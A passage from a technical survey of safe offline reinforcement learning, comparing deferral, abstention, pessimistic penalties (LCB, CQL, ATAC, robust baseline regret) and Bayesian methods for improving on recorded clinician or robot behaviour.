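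Raising N in the grid made the results safer but lowered the average, because the best action was permitted in fewer states. A threshold of 20 worked well for all the methods that use one. If the careless expert takes the best action in the remaining 10% of cases, a state that each trajectory visits once needs about 200 trajectories to collect 20 rows with that action. Until then, the algorithm will usually keep the expert's mistake unless another action qualifies.

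In five Atari games, the algorithm learned good policies from 100,000 recorded steps per game. How bad the recorded play was is unclear. According to the paper's main text, the expert took the worst action half the time, but the appendix describes an expert who followed a partly trained, "reasonable" policy half the time, which would make the data much easier to learn from. A threshold of 5, the lowest value tried, worked best in all five games, so the guarantee does not explain the good performance there.

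The last experiment used intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The states had 29 features, and the 16 actions combined four levels of fluids with four levels of blood-pressure drugs. Sharma and colleagues trained on 500 patient trajectories and evaluated on another 1,000, with N = 50. Decision Points RL was the only method with a higher estimated value than the clinicians. It deferred more than 95% of the time, so it made fewer than three recommendations per patient on average.

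The estimate comes from off-policy evaluation, which has serious weaknesses when used on hospital data. A policy that agrees with the clinicians on 95% of decisions is easier to evaluate than the competing policies, and its estimated value tends to be close to the clinicians' own. The result is therefore better evidence that the method does little harm than that it saves lives.

### Rewarding a learner for abstaining

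Decision Points RL defers when the evidence does not meet its two conditions, regardless of the value of deferring. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) assigns deferral a value. It covers one decision per person between two treatments, with outcomes from 0 to 1. A learner that abstains receives the average outcome of choosing between the treatments by coin toss, plus a bonus p.

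Abstaining then scores higher than either treatment when the two differ by less than 2p. With p = 0.01 and survival rates of 70% and 71%, for example, abstaining scores 71.5%. This scoring favours a learner that abstains when the treatments are close and chooses one when the difference is clear.

The algorithm works with a fixed class of simple rules, such as small decision trees, and doesn't need to estimate the treatment effect for each person. It splits the data in half. On the first half, it finds the rule with the highest importance-weighted value and collects the other rules that do nearly as well. It turns each of these into a rule that abstains wherever the original disagrees with the best one. It then uses the second half to choose among the abstaining rules, with the bonus included in the score.

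Sawarni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result falls short of the best rule in the class by at most a constant times

( d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( p n κ² ),

where d measures how flexible the class is and κ is the smallest probability with which anyone received either treatment. A hundred times as much data reduces this shortfall almost a hundredfold. Without the bonus, the guarantee is proportional to 1/√n, apart from a logarithm, and the same data would reduce it about tenfold.

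The faster rate depends on counting the bonus as a real benefit. With p = 0.01, this is fair if clinicians do at least one percentage point better than a coin toss on the patients the learner leaves to them. Sawarni and colleagues also interpret the bonus as protection against outdated data. If average outcomes may have shifted by up to α since the data were collected, maximising the worst-case result with a coin toss for each abstention is equivalent to using a bonus of α/2.

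The guarantee helps little when coverage is low. At κ = 0.01, the factor 1/κ² is 10,000, and if some patients could never have received one of the treatments, the theorem doesn't apply. Abstention in this framework handles small samples and similar treatments, whereas Decision Points RL can defer on a choice that doesn't appear in the data.

To improve safely on the existing policy, Sawarni and colleagues use its decision wherever the new policy abstains, then test the combined policy on held-out data. They try bonuses for abstaining of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in turn and deploy the first policy that passes, using a stricter test to allow for the five attempts. Raising the bonus removes the doubtful changes first, so they are less likely to make the combined policy fail and block the good changes.

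The abstaining method was compared in simulations with High Confidence Policy Improvement and with testing only the rule that looked best. Across more than 2,000 runs, the error rate stayed at or below the intended 5%. With 500 people or fewer, testing only the best-looking rule did better, probably because splitting the data again and correcting for five attempts makes improvements harder to detect in a small sample. From 1,000 people upwards, the abstaining method found improvements most often and gained the most.

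### Deferring before it is too late

Earlier work on learning to defer mostly concerns classification, where a program labels the easy cases, passes the others to a person, and treats each case separately. In a hospital, a program that defers only once a patient is in trouble may defer too late. Joshi and colleagues therefore compare deferring now with deferring one step later.

Sequential Learning-to-Defer takes a learned policy as given and draws many plausible models of the environment from a Bayesian estimate. In each model, it computes the patient's expected outcome if the expert makes the current decision and if the learned policy makes it, allowing for later deferrals in both cases. It defers to the expert if the expert's decision is better by more than a cost c in a large enough share of the models.

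One test of Sequential Learning-to-Defer has eight states, one of which carries a penalty of 5. The learned policy makes poor choices in three earlier states, where the rewards are still good. Sequential Learning-to-Defer defers in those earlier states, while a version that considers only immediate rewards doesn't defer until the patient reaches the state with the penalty.

| Setting | Learned policy alone | Expert alone | With deferral | Share deferred |
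|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-state problem | −1.80 | 5.49 | 8.03 | 51% |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.93 | 40% |
| HIV records, first case | 5.84 | 14.12 | 14.79 | 34% |
| HIV records, second case | 3.29 | 5.63 | 8.75 | 46% |

The combination scored higher than either policy alone in every setting, although in the first HIV case its lead over the expert was about as large as the margin of error. A weak policy can still contribute if it is better than the expert in some states and the program can identify those states.

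Decision Points RL leaves a decision to the clinicians unless the records favour a change. The method of Joshi and colleagues does the opposite and lets the learned policy decide unless the models favour the expert. Where there are no records, the models reflect only the prior assumptions, so sparse data alone may not trigger a deferral. That default makes sense if the expert's time is scarce, but it is risky for a hospital whose main concern is to do no worse than now.

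### Who makes the deferred decisions

Decision Points RL does not penalise deferral. This is reasonable when clinicians already make every decision and the program only advises them, but the program then saves them hardly any work. It defers more than 95% of decisions, so staff still need to assess every patient and also read the few recommendations it makes.

When a program handles the routine cases and defers the rest to people, they get fewer but harder cases. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a system that sorts wildlife photographs by whether they contain an animal. Deferring on 1% of the images would reduce a month's manual work from about 302 hours to 3. The system was right on 97.8% of the images it classified itself, but would have been right on only 57.7% of those it deferred.

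### Whether people still act as the records show

Every guarantee for deferral assumes that the person who receives the decision acts like the logged behaviour policy. Joshi and colleagues assume this in their experiments, where the "experts" were policies estimated from data or taken from treatment guidelines. With real people, the assumption can fail if they don't follow all the recommendations, or if the program changes how they make the decisions left to them.

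People often override advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a program's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. The paper also shows that following most of the advice can be worse than following none of it. In its example, current practice is worth 0.5. A new treatment would be worth 0.55 with the right follow-up, but practitioners follow it up badly without advice. If they accept each recommendation with probability 0.9 and otherwise act as before, the value falls to 0.455. With probability 0.5, it falls to 0.275. For any partial level of adherence, the paper constructs a problem in which the loss is arbitrarily large.

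Decision Points RL largely avoids this problem because it compares each action with current practice assuming that clinicians make all the later decisions. In the example, the new treatment looks bad under this assumption, so the algorithm would reject it. If clinicians follow a recommendation with probability θ and otherwise act as before, the average advantage in that state is θ times the advantage of the recommended action. When every recommended action truly has a non-negative advantage, partial adherence can therefore reduce the gain but cannot cause a loss. However, the algorithm misses improvements that require two changes together, such as a new treatment with a new follow-up.

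This argument doesn't cover changes in how people make the deferred decisions. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people photographs on which the system had deferred. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw only the photograph, and 61.9% when a message told them that the system had deferred. Showing them the system's guess lowered their accuracy overall. On images where that guess was wrong, people who saw it without a deferral message were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% under the other conditions.

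The participants were mostly not experts, and Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern in every setting. But small changes of this kind matter when a program defers on nearly every decision. If its recommendations on 5% of decisions have an average advantage of 0.02, the gain would disappear if clinicians did about 0.001 worse per decision on the other 95%, and double if they did better by the same amount. The old records can't show which will happen, because the clinicians in them weren't working with the program.

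Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, expect that switching control between a person and a program adds to the person's mental load and may worsen their decisions in ways that are hard to predict. They therefore train in two stages. The first uses records of people working alone. The second lets the person and the program act together, and adjusts both the program's policy and the rule for handing over control. They tested this only in a simulated driving task. A hospital that has only its records can carry out only the first stage.

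## Subtracting value for uncertainty or for distance from the data

SPIBB and Decision Points RL need a rule for when to fall back on the behaviour policy. Supporters of pessimism argue that a learner doesn't need one if it scores every policy by a low estimate of its value. Actions with few records then score badly, and the learner avoids them as long as the data support something better. The behaviour policy usually has plenty of records, so its low estimate is close to its true value, and another policy replaces it only if that policy's low estimate is higher.

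### The lower-confidence-bound rule

In a problem with one state, a pessimistic learner chooses the action with the highest lower confidence bound (LCB). Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, use the bound

L(a) = average reward of a − √( ln(K/δ) / (2 n(a)) ),

where K is the number of actions and n(a) is the count. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, all K bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

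In the example with 21 actions and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.055 for A and 1.74 for an action with a single row. A's lower bound is about 0.595, while a rare action whose only row has a reward of 1 has a lower bound of −0.74. The learner therefore chooses A every time and earns 0.65, compared with 0.643 for the behaviour policy and 0.3 for the naive learner.

The rule can still find a rare action that is truly better. If one of the twenty always earned the reward, its bound would overtake A's after 24 rows with that action, which the behaviour policy would take about 24,500 decisions to produce. The Hoeffding test of a whole policy needed about 12 million decisions.

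### Why one well-covered policy is enough

Jiang and Xie give a short proof that the LCB rule works. Write R(a) for the true reward of an action, â for the action with the highest bound, and c for any action one would like to match. If the bounds hold, R(â) is at least L(â), which is at least L(c) because the learner chose â. Therefore

R(c) − R(â) ≤ R(c) − L(c).

The loss depends only on how far the learner underestimates c. The bound for naive algorithms also included the largest overestimate of any option, but a valid lower bound never overestimates. For A, the underestimate is at most twice the margin, or about 0.11, however little data there is on the other twenty actions.

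The same argument works if c is the behaviour policy. Sentenac and colleagues show that the LCB rule does worse than the behaviour policy by at most twice the average margin of the actions the behaviour policy takes. In the example, this limit is about 0.18, and a hundred times as much data would reduce it to 0.018. Other rules can match the LCB rule's worst-case loss relative to the best action, but the LCB rule has the better guarantee relative to the behaviour policy when the data are uneven.

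For sequences of decisions, Jiang and Xie describe a learner that keeps every candidate Q function consistent with the data and scores a policy by the lowest value any of them gives. The policy with the highest score falls short of a comparison policy c by at most a constant times

V_max/(1 − γ) × √( C_c × log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ),

where |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate Q functions and policies. A learner that trusts its best estimates has the same bound with the largest coefficient of any policy in place of C_c. In the 21-action example, the two coefficients are 1,020 and 1.02, so pessimism makes the bound about 32 times smaller.

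This is the strongest argument for doing without a separate fallback. The behaviour policy has a coefficient of 1, so the possible loss relative to it shrinks as the dataset grows, even if the data cover no other policy. If the data also cover a better policy, the same learner can find it.

Pessimism isn't always the best way to use good records, though. In the example, action A makes up 98% of the rows, so a clinic could find it by choosing the most common action, without looking at any rewards. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that in one-state problems with near-expert data like these, the LCB rule does not reach the best possible rate unless the designer knows how the data were composed.

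### Penalties for uncertainty

Pessimistic value iteration, a method by Jin, Yang and Wang that Jiang and Xie describe, applies the same idea at every decision. It works like fitted-Q, but after each round of fitting it subtracts a penalty b(s, a) from the value of each state-action pair. The penalty is at least as large as the likely error for that pair. The next round builds its targets from the reduced values. With a table of counts, the penalty is proportional to 1/√n(s, a).

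In the earlier example with states X and Y, a lucky rare action in Y made fluids in X look worth 0.99 instead of 0.64. With the LCB penalty, Y is worth 0.595. Fluids in X also have 1,000 rows, so if they get the same penalty of 0.055, their value is 0.99 × 0.595 − 0.055, or about 0.53. The estimate is now about 0.11 too low.

Like overestimates, these penalties accumulate. When γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.055 at every step adds up to 5.5, in a problem where no true value exceeds 1. Under the method's guarantee, the learned policy can fall short of a comparison policy by up to twice the discounted total of the penalties along the comparison policy's path.

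The penalty also has to be right for every state-action pair. If Q is linear in known features, a formula from ordinary regression gives a valid penalty, which is large when a pair's features are unlike those in the data. Neural networks have no equally reliable formula. A common substitute applies the linear formula to the network's last layer, but Jiang and Xie point out that the guarantee then no longer holds.

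### Penalties for distance: Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) avoids estimating uncertainty. It lowers the value of actions that the learned policy takes more often than the behaviour policy did. As Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it, CQL chooses the Q function that minimises

½ E[(Q(s, a) − target)²] + α × ( E[Q(s, a′)] − E[Q(s, a)] ),

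where s and a come from the dataset, and a′ is an action that the learned policy π would take in s. The first part is the usual fitting error. The second pushes down the values of the learned policy's actions and pushes up those of the recorded ones, with a strength α that the user sets. Levine and colleagues note that pushing values down everywhere also prevents overestimates, but tends to make the estimates far too low.

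If Q can take a separate value for each pair, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α × ( π(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1 ).

An action that the learned policy takes ten times as often as the clinicians did loses 9α, and one that it takes less often than they did gains a little. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the penalty, averaged over the learned policy's own actions, is α times Σ (π − β)²/β. This sum, called the chi-squared divergence, measures the distance between the two policies and is zero only when they are the same. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the resulting estimate of a policy's value is a lower bound on the true value if the policy changes slowly during training.

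The choice of α matters a great deal. In a typical dataset for the 21-action example, A averages 0.65 and six of the rare actions gave a reward on their only row. The policy with the highest penalised value is then as follows.

| α | Probability of A | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0.300 |
| 0.01 | 89.2% | 0.612 |
| 0.1 | 98.4% | 0.644 |
| 0.3 | 99.1% | 0.647 |
| 1 | 98.4% | 0.644 |
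| Behaviour policy | 98.0% | 0.643 |

With a small α, the learner spreads its choices over the six lucky actions and does as badly as a naive learner. With a large α, it returns to the behaviour policy. The best values are in between and gain about half of the possible improvement.

CQL's penalty depends on proportions, so it stays the same if every count grows a hundredfold. Suppose every rare action now has 100 rows, and one action yielded a reward in all 100 of its rows. Its lower confidence bound is 0.83, so the LCB rule chooses it at every decision. With α = 0.3, CQL raises its probability only from 0.10% to 0.16%. A designer could lower α to suit the larger dataset, but would have to know by how much.

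The opposite problem arises in a small, balanced dataset. With three rows for each of two treatments, CQL subtracts only α from the estimated value of always choosing one of them, although neither treatment's average is reliable.

A distance penalty also relies on the behaviour policy being worth staying close to. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, CQL learned from mixtures of expert and random data for two simulated walking robots, and its scores fell as the random share grew. Scores would fall this way if the penalty on expert actions rose as those actions became rarer in the data.

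Many other methods use the logarithm of π/β as the penalty. In the 21-action example, the penalty for always choosing one rare action is 1,019α under CQL but only about 6.9α with the logarithm. Jiang and Xie call the logarithm a very weak restraint for this reason, and cite work on language models in which it failed to keep policies near the data.

### The best worst case and the safest change

So far, pessimism has meant choosing the policy with the highest worst-case return. A hospital that wants to do no worse than now may instead prefer the policy with the largest worst-case *gain* over current practice. Jiang and Xie point out that these objectives can favour different policies when the learner considers several possible environments.

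Suppose clinicians always give treatment 1 to a certain kind of patient, and 27 of 45 recorded patients survived. Hoeffding's inequality puts the survival rate between roughly 40% and 80%. Treatment 2 has a survival rate of 50%, which a large trial has established almost exactly. The table compares three objectives, including regret, the loss relative to whichever treatment is truly better.

| Objective | Share given treatment 2 | Worst survival rate | Worst change from current practice |
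|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst-case return | 100% | 50% | −30 points |
| Best worst-case gain | 0% | 40% | 0 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 25% | 42.5% | −7.5 points |

A learner that maximises the worst-case return can replace a current treatment whose estimated survival rate is 60% with one whose rate is 50%. This is reasonable for someone who must avoid very low survival, but it is a poor way to improve on current practice, because patients already bear the risk that the current treatment is worse than estimated.

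If the hospital knew the value of current practice exactly, maximising the return and maximising the gain would lead to the same choice, because they would differ by a constant. The choice between them matters most when the dataset is small, or when both policies lead to the same poorly understood states.

### Robust baseline regret

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, maximise the gain directly. Their method considers all environments M whose transition probabilities lie within an error margin of the estimates, and looks for the policy that maximises

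min over M of ( J_M(π) − J_M(β) ).

Both policies are compared in the same environment. Copying β gives a gain of zero in every environment, so the highest achievable worst-case gain is at least zero. A policy that achieves it therefore performs at least as well as β if the true environment is among those considered.

A more common approach accepts a policy only if its lowest possible return exceeds the highest possible return of β. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which this test rejects a better policy. The new policy earns 1 more than β at the start, and both policies then reach a state that adds either −10 or +10. The new policy therefore earns −9 or 11, while β earns −10 or 10. The test rejects the new policy because −9 is less than 10, even though the new policy earns 1 more than β in either case, and it would also reject β if β were compared with itself.

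The best policy may have to choose actions at random. In another of their examples, one action gains 1 over β in the first possible environment and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees a gain by itself, but choosing between them by a coin toss guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

The drawback is that the problem is NP-hard, as Petrik and colleagues prove, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Even finding the worst environment for one given policy is NP-hard, because a single environment has to be both bad for the new policy and good for β.

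Their practical algorithm assumes that the estimated transitions for β's own actions are exact. This fixes the value of β and lets standard methods solve the problem quickly. The assumption is plausible in states that β often visits, but the safety guarantee depends on it. The remaining error margins come from counts and, like the shield's intervals, can be too wide to rule out any outcome. In a problem the size of SPIBB's test grid, they are that wide for every pair with twelve rows or fewer.

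Petrik and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid that represents customers using a website, and on buying and selling energy with a battery. When data were scarce, it improved on β more than the alternatives, whereas planning with the estimated model alone could do much worse than β. In the battery problem, the physics was known and only how prices moved between ten levels was uncertain, so the algorithm had far less to learn than one might expect from the problem's 1,000 state-action pairs. Those results are averages of only five runs.

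### Adversarially Trained Actor Critic

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bring the same objective to problems that need neural networks. They call it relative pessimism, as opposed to the absolute pessimism of maximising a low estimate of the return. Their method, ATAC, trains two networks against each other. An actor proposes a policy π, and a critic looks for a value function f that makes π look as bad as possible compared with the recorded actions. The critic minimises

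E[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ] + λ × (inconsistency of f with the recorded rewards and transitions),

where s and a come from the data, and f(s, π) is the average of f over the actions π takes in s. The actor then changes π to raise the first term.

The reason this protects the behaviour policy is a version of the performance difference lemma with the two policies' roles exchanged:

J(π) − J(β) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ Q_π(s, π) − Q_π(s, a) ],

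with s and a drawn from the behaviour policy's occupancy. The data follow that occupancy, so the mismatch in the original version disappears. However, the formula now needs the new policy's values Q_π, which the data may not determine.

The critic handles this by taking the worst case. It can choose Q_π, which has no inconsistency, so its minimum is at most (1 − γ) times the true gain. The inconsistency term is never negative, so the first term alone also stays within that bound. If the actor copies β, the first term is zero whatever f the critic picks. The actor can therefore always get a score of zero, and any policy with a positive score is a real improvement over β.

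This argument holds for every λ ≥ 0. At λ = 0, the critic does not use the rewards, and the actor's safest response is to imitate the behaviour policy. Raising λ restricts the critic to value functions that fit the data, which lets the actor improve on the behaviour policy.

With n rows, the learned policy can be worse than β by at most a constant times

V_max/(1 − γ) × √(d/n) + λ V_max² d / ((1 − γ) n),

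plus the actor's optimisation error, where d measures how flexible the networks are. The possible loss disappears with more data as long as λ grows more slowly than n. By contrast, absolute pessimism is safe only if λ is well chosen.

The proof assumes that the critic can represent Q_π for every policy the actor considers, that the actor can represent β, and that the actor's optimisation succeeds. Cheng and colleagues know of a provably efficient optimiser only for linear value functions and one family of policies.

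The ATAC experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets for simulated robots. The table gives median scores over ten training runs for some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Behaviour policy | Relative pessimism (ATAC) | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
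| Door, expert | 100.5 | 99.3 | 48.3 |
| Pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
| Relocate, human | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Relative pessimism was much safer than absolute pessimism on several datasets that contained expert behaviour. On one Hopper dataset, it beat the behaviour policy at every λ from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range.

In the last two rows, the guarantee fails completely. On all the datasets of human demonstrations, and on others made by imitating those demonstrations, ATAC did worse than the behaviour policy at every setting, and so did all the other methods tested. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the actor could not represent β, because people's actions may depend on earlier events as well as the current state. A clinician's decisions may also depend on things missing from the recorded state, so a hospital can't assume that the actor can represent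 β.

*Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach so that it can improve on any reference policy, even one that did not produce the data.

### A comparison theorem for mixtures

Kim and Oh prove a different guarantee for CPQL, a variant of CQL. CQL builds each target from one recorded step and an estimate of what follows. CPQL uses several consecutive recorded steps, so its targets depend less on estimates. It learns the values of a mixture policy that follows β with probability p and the learned policy π otherwise.

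If π maximises the mixture's penalised value, then

J(mixture) ≥ J(β) + α(1 − p)/(1 − γ) × E[ Σ (π − β)²/β ],

where the sum runs over actions and the average is over the states that the mixture visits. Copying β incurs no penalty, so the best penalised value is at least J(β). The mixture's true value is higher than its penalised value by the size of the penalty, which gives the last term.

In this form, the theorem leaves out sampling error and compares the mixture with β as estimated from the dataset, so it doesn't address the main danger of low coverage. Without sampling error, even the naive learner would choose A in the 21-action example. Kim and Oh explain that once sampling error is included, α must be large enough for the penalty to outweigh that error. But their bound on the distance from the optimal policy can get worse as α rises.

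The theorem also covers only the mixture, but the algorithm trains π as a separate network, and the reported scores appear to be for π alone. On 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, CPQL's scores total 1,252, compared with 1,010 for CQL, and depend less on α than CQL's do. On the human demonstrations for the pen task, CPQL scored 72.1, far below the 207.8 that Cheng and colleagues report for the behaviour policy.

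### Choosing the size of the penalty

Every method here has a setting that controls how cautious it is, and the user has to choose it without trying the resulting policies. In the CQL table above, we can tell which values of α improve on the behaviour policy only because the last column gives the true rewards. Cheng and colleagues chose λ for each dataset by running policies in the simulator. They suggest that a user could start at λ = 0 and raise λ until performance drops, but this requires deploying each policy in turn.

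It is hard to compare settings on held-out data, as one would in most of machine learning, because the records don't contain the true Q values. One could instead check each state's value against the reward plus the value of the next state, but this check can favour wrong values. Suppose half of the patients in some state go on to a good state, where the reward is always 1, and half to a bad state, where it is 0. Ignoring discounting, the true values of the three states are 0.5, 1 and 0. These have a mean squared error of 0.25 at the first step and 0 at the second. Changing the good state's value to 0.75 and the bad state's to 0.25 gives an error of 0.0625 at each step, so the wrong values look better.

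Jiang and Xie explain that standard methods can't reliably choose between two candidate Q functions, even when one is exactly right, unless the user supplies another set of functions to correct for noise. They describe a tournament method that doesn't need this set, but it requires a complicated form of coverage, different from the usual coefficient.

### Caution about rarely seen states

In the earlier forest example, a penalty for each poorly recorded pair can rule out an action whose overall result is well known. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the LCB margin for a forest state with four rows is about 0.93, which removes nearly all of its value. The margin for the 200 trajectories taken together is only about 0.09.

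The learner avoids the forest because its value estimate allows for all 50 states being much worse than they look, even though the trajectories together make that very unlikely. Using several recorded steps, as CPQL does, should reduce this problem because the targets then include more of the observed outcomes. But those outcomes depend on what the behaviour policy did in the forest, so they are weaker evidence about a policy that would act differently there.

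### Lower bounds when values have to generalise

With many states, the learner has to estimate the values of some state-action pairs from what it knows about others. This section's bounds for accurate evaluation assume that the candidate Q functions include the right one, and that applying one step of lookahead to any candidate gives another candidate.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) showed that this is impossible in general, even for linear functions. They constructed problems in which every policy's Q function is linear in known features and the data cover all the features well, but any method needs a number of rows that grows exponentially with the horizon to evaluate a policy. Their coverage condition concerns features and doesn't limit the concentrability coefficient. According to Jiang and Xie, Foster and colleagues (2021) showed that accurate evaluation can remain intractable even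 when that coefficient is bounded and the candidates include the true Q function.

These results limit how reliably any method can find a much better policy, but they don't rule out safe improvement. ATAC's guarantee relative to the behaviour policy doesn't need the lookahead condition, because the actor can match that policy without an accurate estimate of any policy's value.

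## The case for optimising despite thin data

A cautious learner assumes that an action with little data is worse than it looks. This helps if the behaviour policy avoided bad actions, and hurts if it overlooked good ones. Critics of caution as a general rule argue that theory does not show it to be better than other approaches, that a reasonable prior makes it unnecessary, and that safety guarantees don't cover its downside.

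### Three rules with the same worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study problems with one state. They consider rules that score each action by

average reward of a + α/√n(a)

and choose the highest score. A negative α gives the pessimistic LCB rule, and α = 0 gives the greedy rule that the naive learner follows. A positive α gives an optimistic rule, which favours poorly known actions. Optimism helps online learners to explore, but it seems a strange choice for a learner that cannot explore.

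Yet all three rules have the same worst-case loss up to a logarithmic factor, provided α is not too far from zero in either direction, and no other rule can beat them by more than that factor. The number of rows for the least-sampled action determines this loss, because that action may be the best one, in which case the pessimistic rule misses it. In other problems, the greedy rule picks a bad action with equally few rows.

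The result undermines the claim that worst-case theory requires pessimism, but worst-case optimality is a low standard. In the example with 21 actions, the naive learner's loss is 0.35, and the upper bound would fall to that level only if every action had about 5,700 rows. If some action has only one row, even choosing at random is worst-case optimal up to a constant factor.

Xiao and colleagues therefore compare the rules on particular problems. The LCB rule does well if at least one good action has many rows of data. The optimistic rule does well if there is a good action and every action worse than it has many rows, since no bad action can then look good by luck. The greedy rule's guarantee needs both conditions. In simulations with 100 actions, the LCB rule did best when the behaviour policy mostly took one good action, and the optimistic rule did best when that policy rarely took the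 best actions and spread its choices evenly over the rest.

They also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem where its loss is many times that of another rule whose worst-case loss is near-optimal, and this ratio grows without limit as the data increase. However, both losses can be tiny. With 100 rows for each of two actions, the proof uses true averages of 1 and 0, for which a greedy learner's expected loss is less than a trillionth.

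Defenders of caution can reply that pessimism does better in the more common problems. Suppose one of 21 actions, picked at random, has very many rows and the others have one each. The LCB rule then has a better guarantee than the optimistic rule at least 95% of the time, and more often if a competent behaviour policy picked the action. With two actions, the figure falls to 50%. A hospital choosing between two treatments therefore needs some reason to believe its clinicians' preference is informative before relying on this argument.

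### The value judgement behind pessimism

Xiao and colleagues find a criterion that favours the LCB rule. They divide a rule's loss by how hard it would be to estimate the best action's value if that action were already known. Under this criterion, the LCB rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the greedy and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily worse.

The difficulty is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of rows for the best action. It is about 32 times greater with one row than with 1,000, so a loss of 0.32 with one row counts the same as a loss of 0.01 with 1,000. The criterion therefore penalises a learner much less for missing an excellent action with few rows than for missing one with many.

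That is a sensible way to judge how well a learner used its data. But a patient who misses a better treatment loses just as much if that treatment was rare in the data. Anyone who cares about total harm has no obvious reason to discount those losses.

One reply is that no method can reliably avoid losses caused by uncertainty about the best policy. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) shows that this uncertainty enters the lower bound on what any method can achieve. A hospital that measures losses against current practice has another reason to accept the weighting, because its records usually cover current practice well.

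### Maximising expected value with a prior

A worst-case analysis does not account for how probable the worst case is. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over what the actions might be worth, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. It then chooses the action with the highest posterior mean. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, argues that no other rule does better on average if the prior is right. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) makes the same argument for this greedy choice.

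An action's posterior mean is, by definition, its expected reward given the dataset. Choosing the action with the highest posterior mean therefore maximises expected reward for that dataset. This is true of every dataset, so it is also true on average, and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty before choosing cannot raise the average reward.

Choosing the action with the highest posterior mean differs from choosing the one with the highest raw average, because the posterior mean pulls each average towards the prior, most strongly where there are few rows. It also removes the optimiser's curse, because the expected value of the chosen action, given the data, equals its estimate.

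In the 21-action example, A's estimate is close to 0.65 under any of the priors below, but the prior strongly affects the estimates for the twenty actions with one row each. A prior "worth 10 rows" has as much influence as ten earlier observations.

| Prior for each action | Estimate for a rare action that paid once | Usual choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw averages) | 1.00 | A rare action | 0.30 |
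| Mean 0.3, worth 10 rows | 0.36 | A | 0.65 |
| All averages from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.67 | A rare action | 0.34 |
| Mean 0.7, worth 10 rows | 0.73 | A rare action | 0.30 |

With the sound prior, the learner chooses A every time without any penalty for uncertainty. It can also recognise a good action sooner than the LCB rule. If one rare action always gave a reward, the learner would switch to it after about 11 rows, compared with 24 for the LCB rule.

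Under the third prior, a rare action is as likely to average above 0.7 as below 0.3. Although this looks neutral, a single lucky reward is then enough for the failure to recur in nearly nine cases out of ten.

The data can't always correct a wrong prior. In a typical dataset, six of the twenty rare actions paid on their only row. This is expected if every rare action pays 30% of the time, but also if each has a 30% chance of being one that always pays and otherwise never pays. With one row per action, any given dataset is as likely under one assumption as under the other. Choosing an action that paid earns 0.3 on average under the first assumption and 1 under the second, so the learner's choice depends entirely on what it assumed beforehand.

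The main objection to the Bayesian case is that the prior may be wrong. Aouali's theorems assume a correct prior, and what guarantees hold under a wrong one is an open question. The experiments are more encouraging, because on problems built from film ratings, Aouali's method learned its prior by grouping similar films and beat the alternatives, even though the problems were not built to have the structure it assumed. However, the behaviour policy chose films uniformly at random, so the data was thin but not skewed towards a few films.

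*A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (2013) compared Bayesian learners that could still explore, and the method that did best with a reasonable prior did worst with a misleading one. The Bayesian argument also relies on an average, which suits a company that makes thousands of similar decisions better than a hospital that makes one.

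### A Bayesian method without penalties

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tests the Bayesian approach on simulated robots. Its method, NEUBAY, trains 100 neural network models of the environment on the same data and treats them as equally plausible. It then trains a policy to do well on average across the models, with no penalty for uncertainty. The policy's actions depend on what has happened so far in a run, so it can adjust as it becomes clearer which models fit.

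NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 83.6 for the best cautious method. On six maze datasets, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9. A strong penalty lowered NEUBAY's locomotion average to 57.4, while weak penalties made almost no difference. But on one Hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

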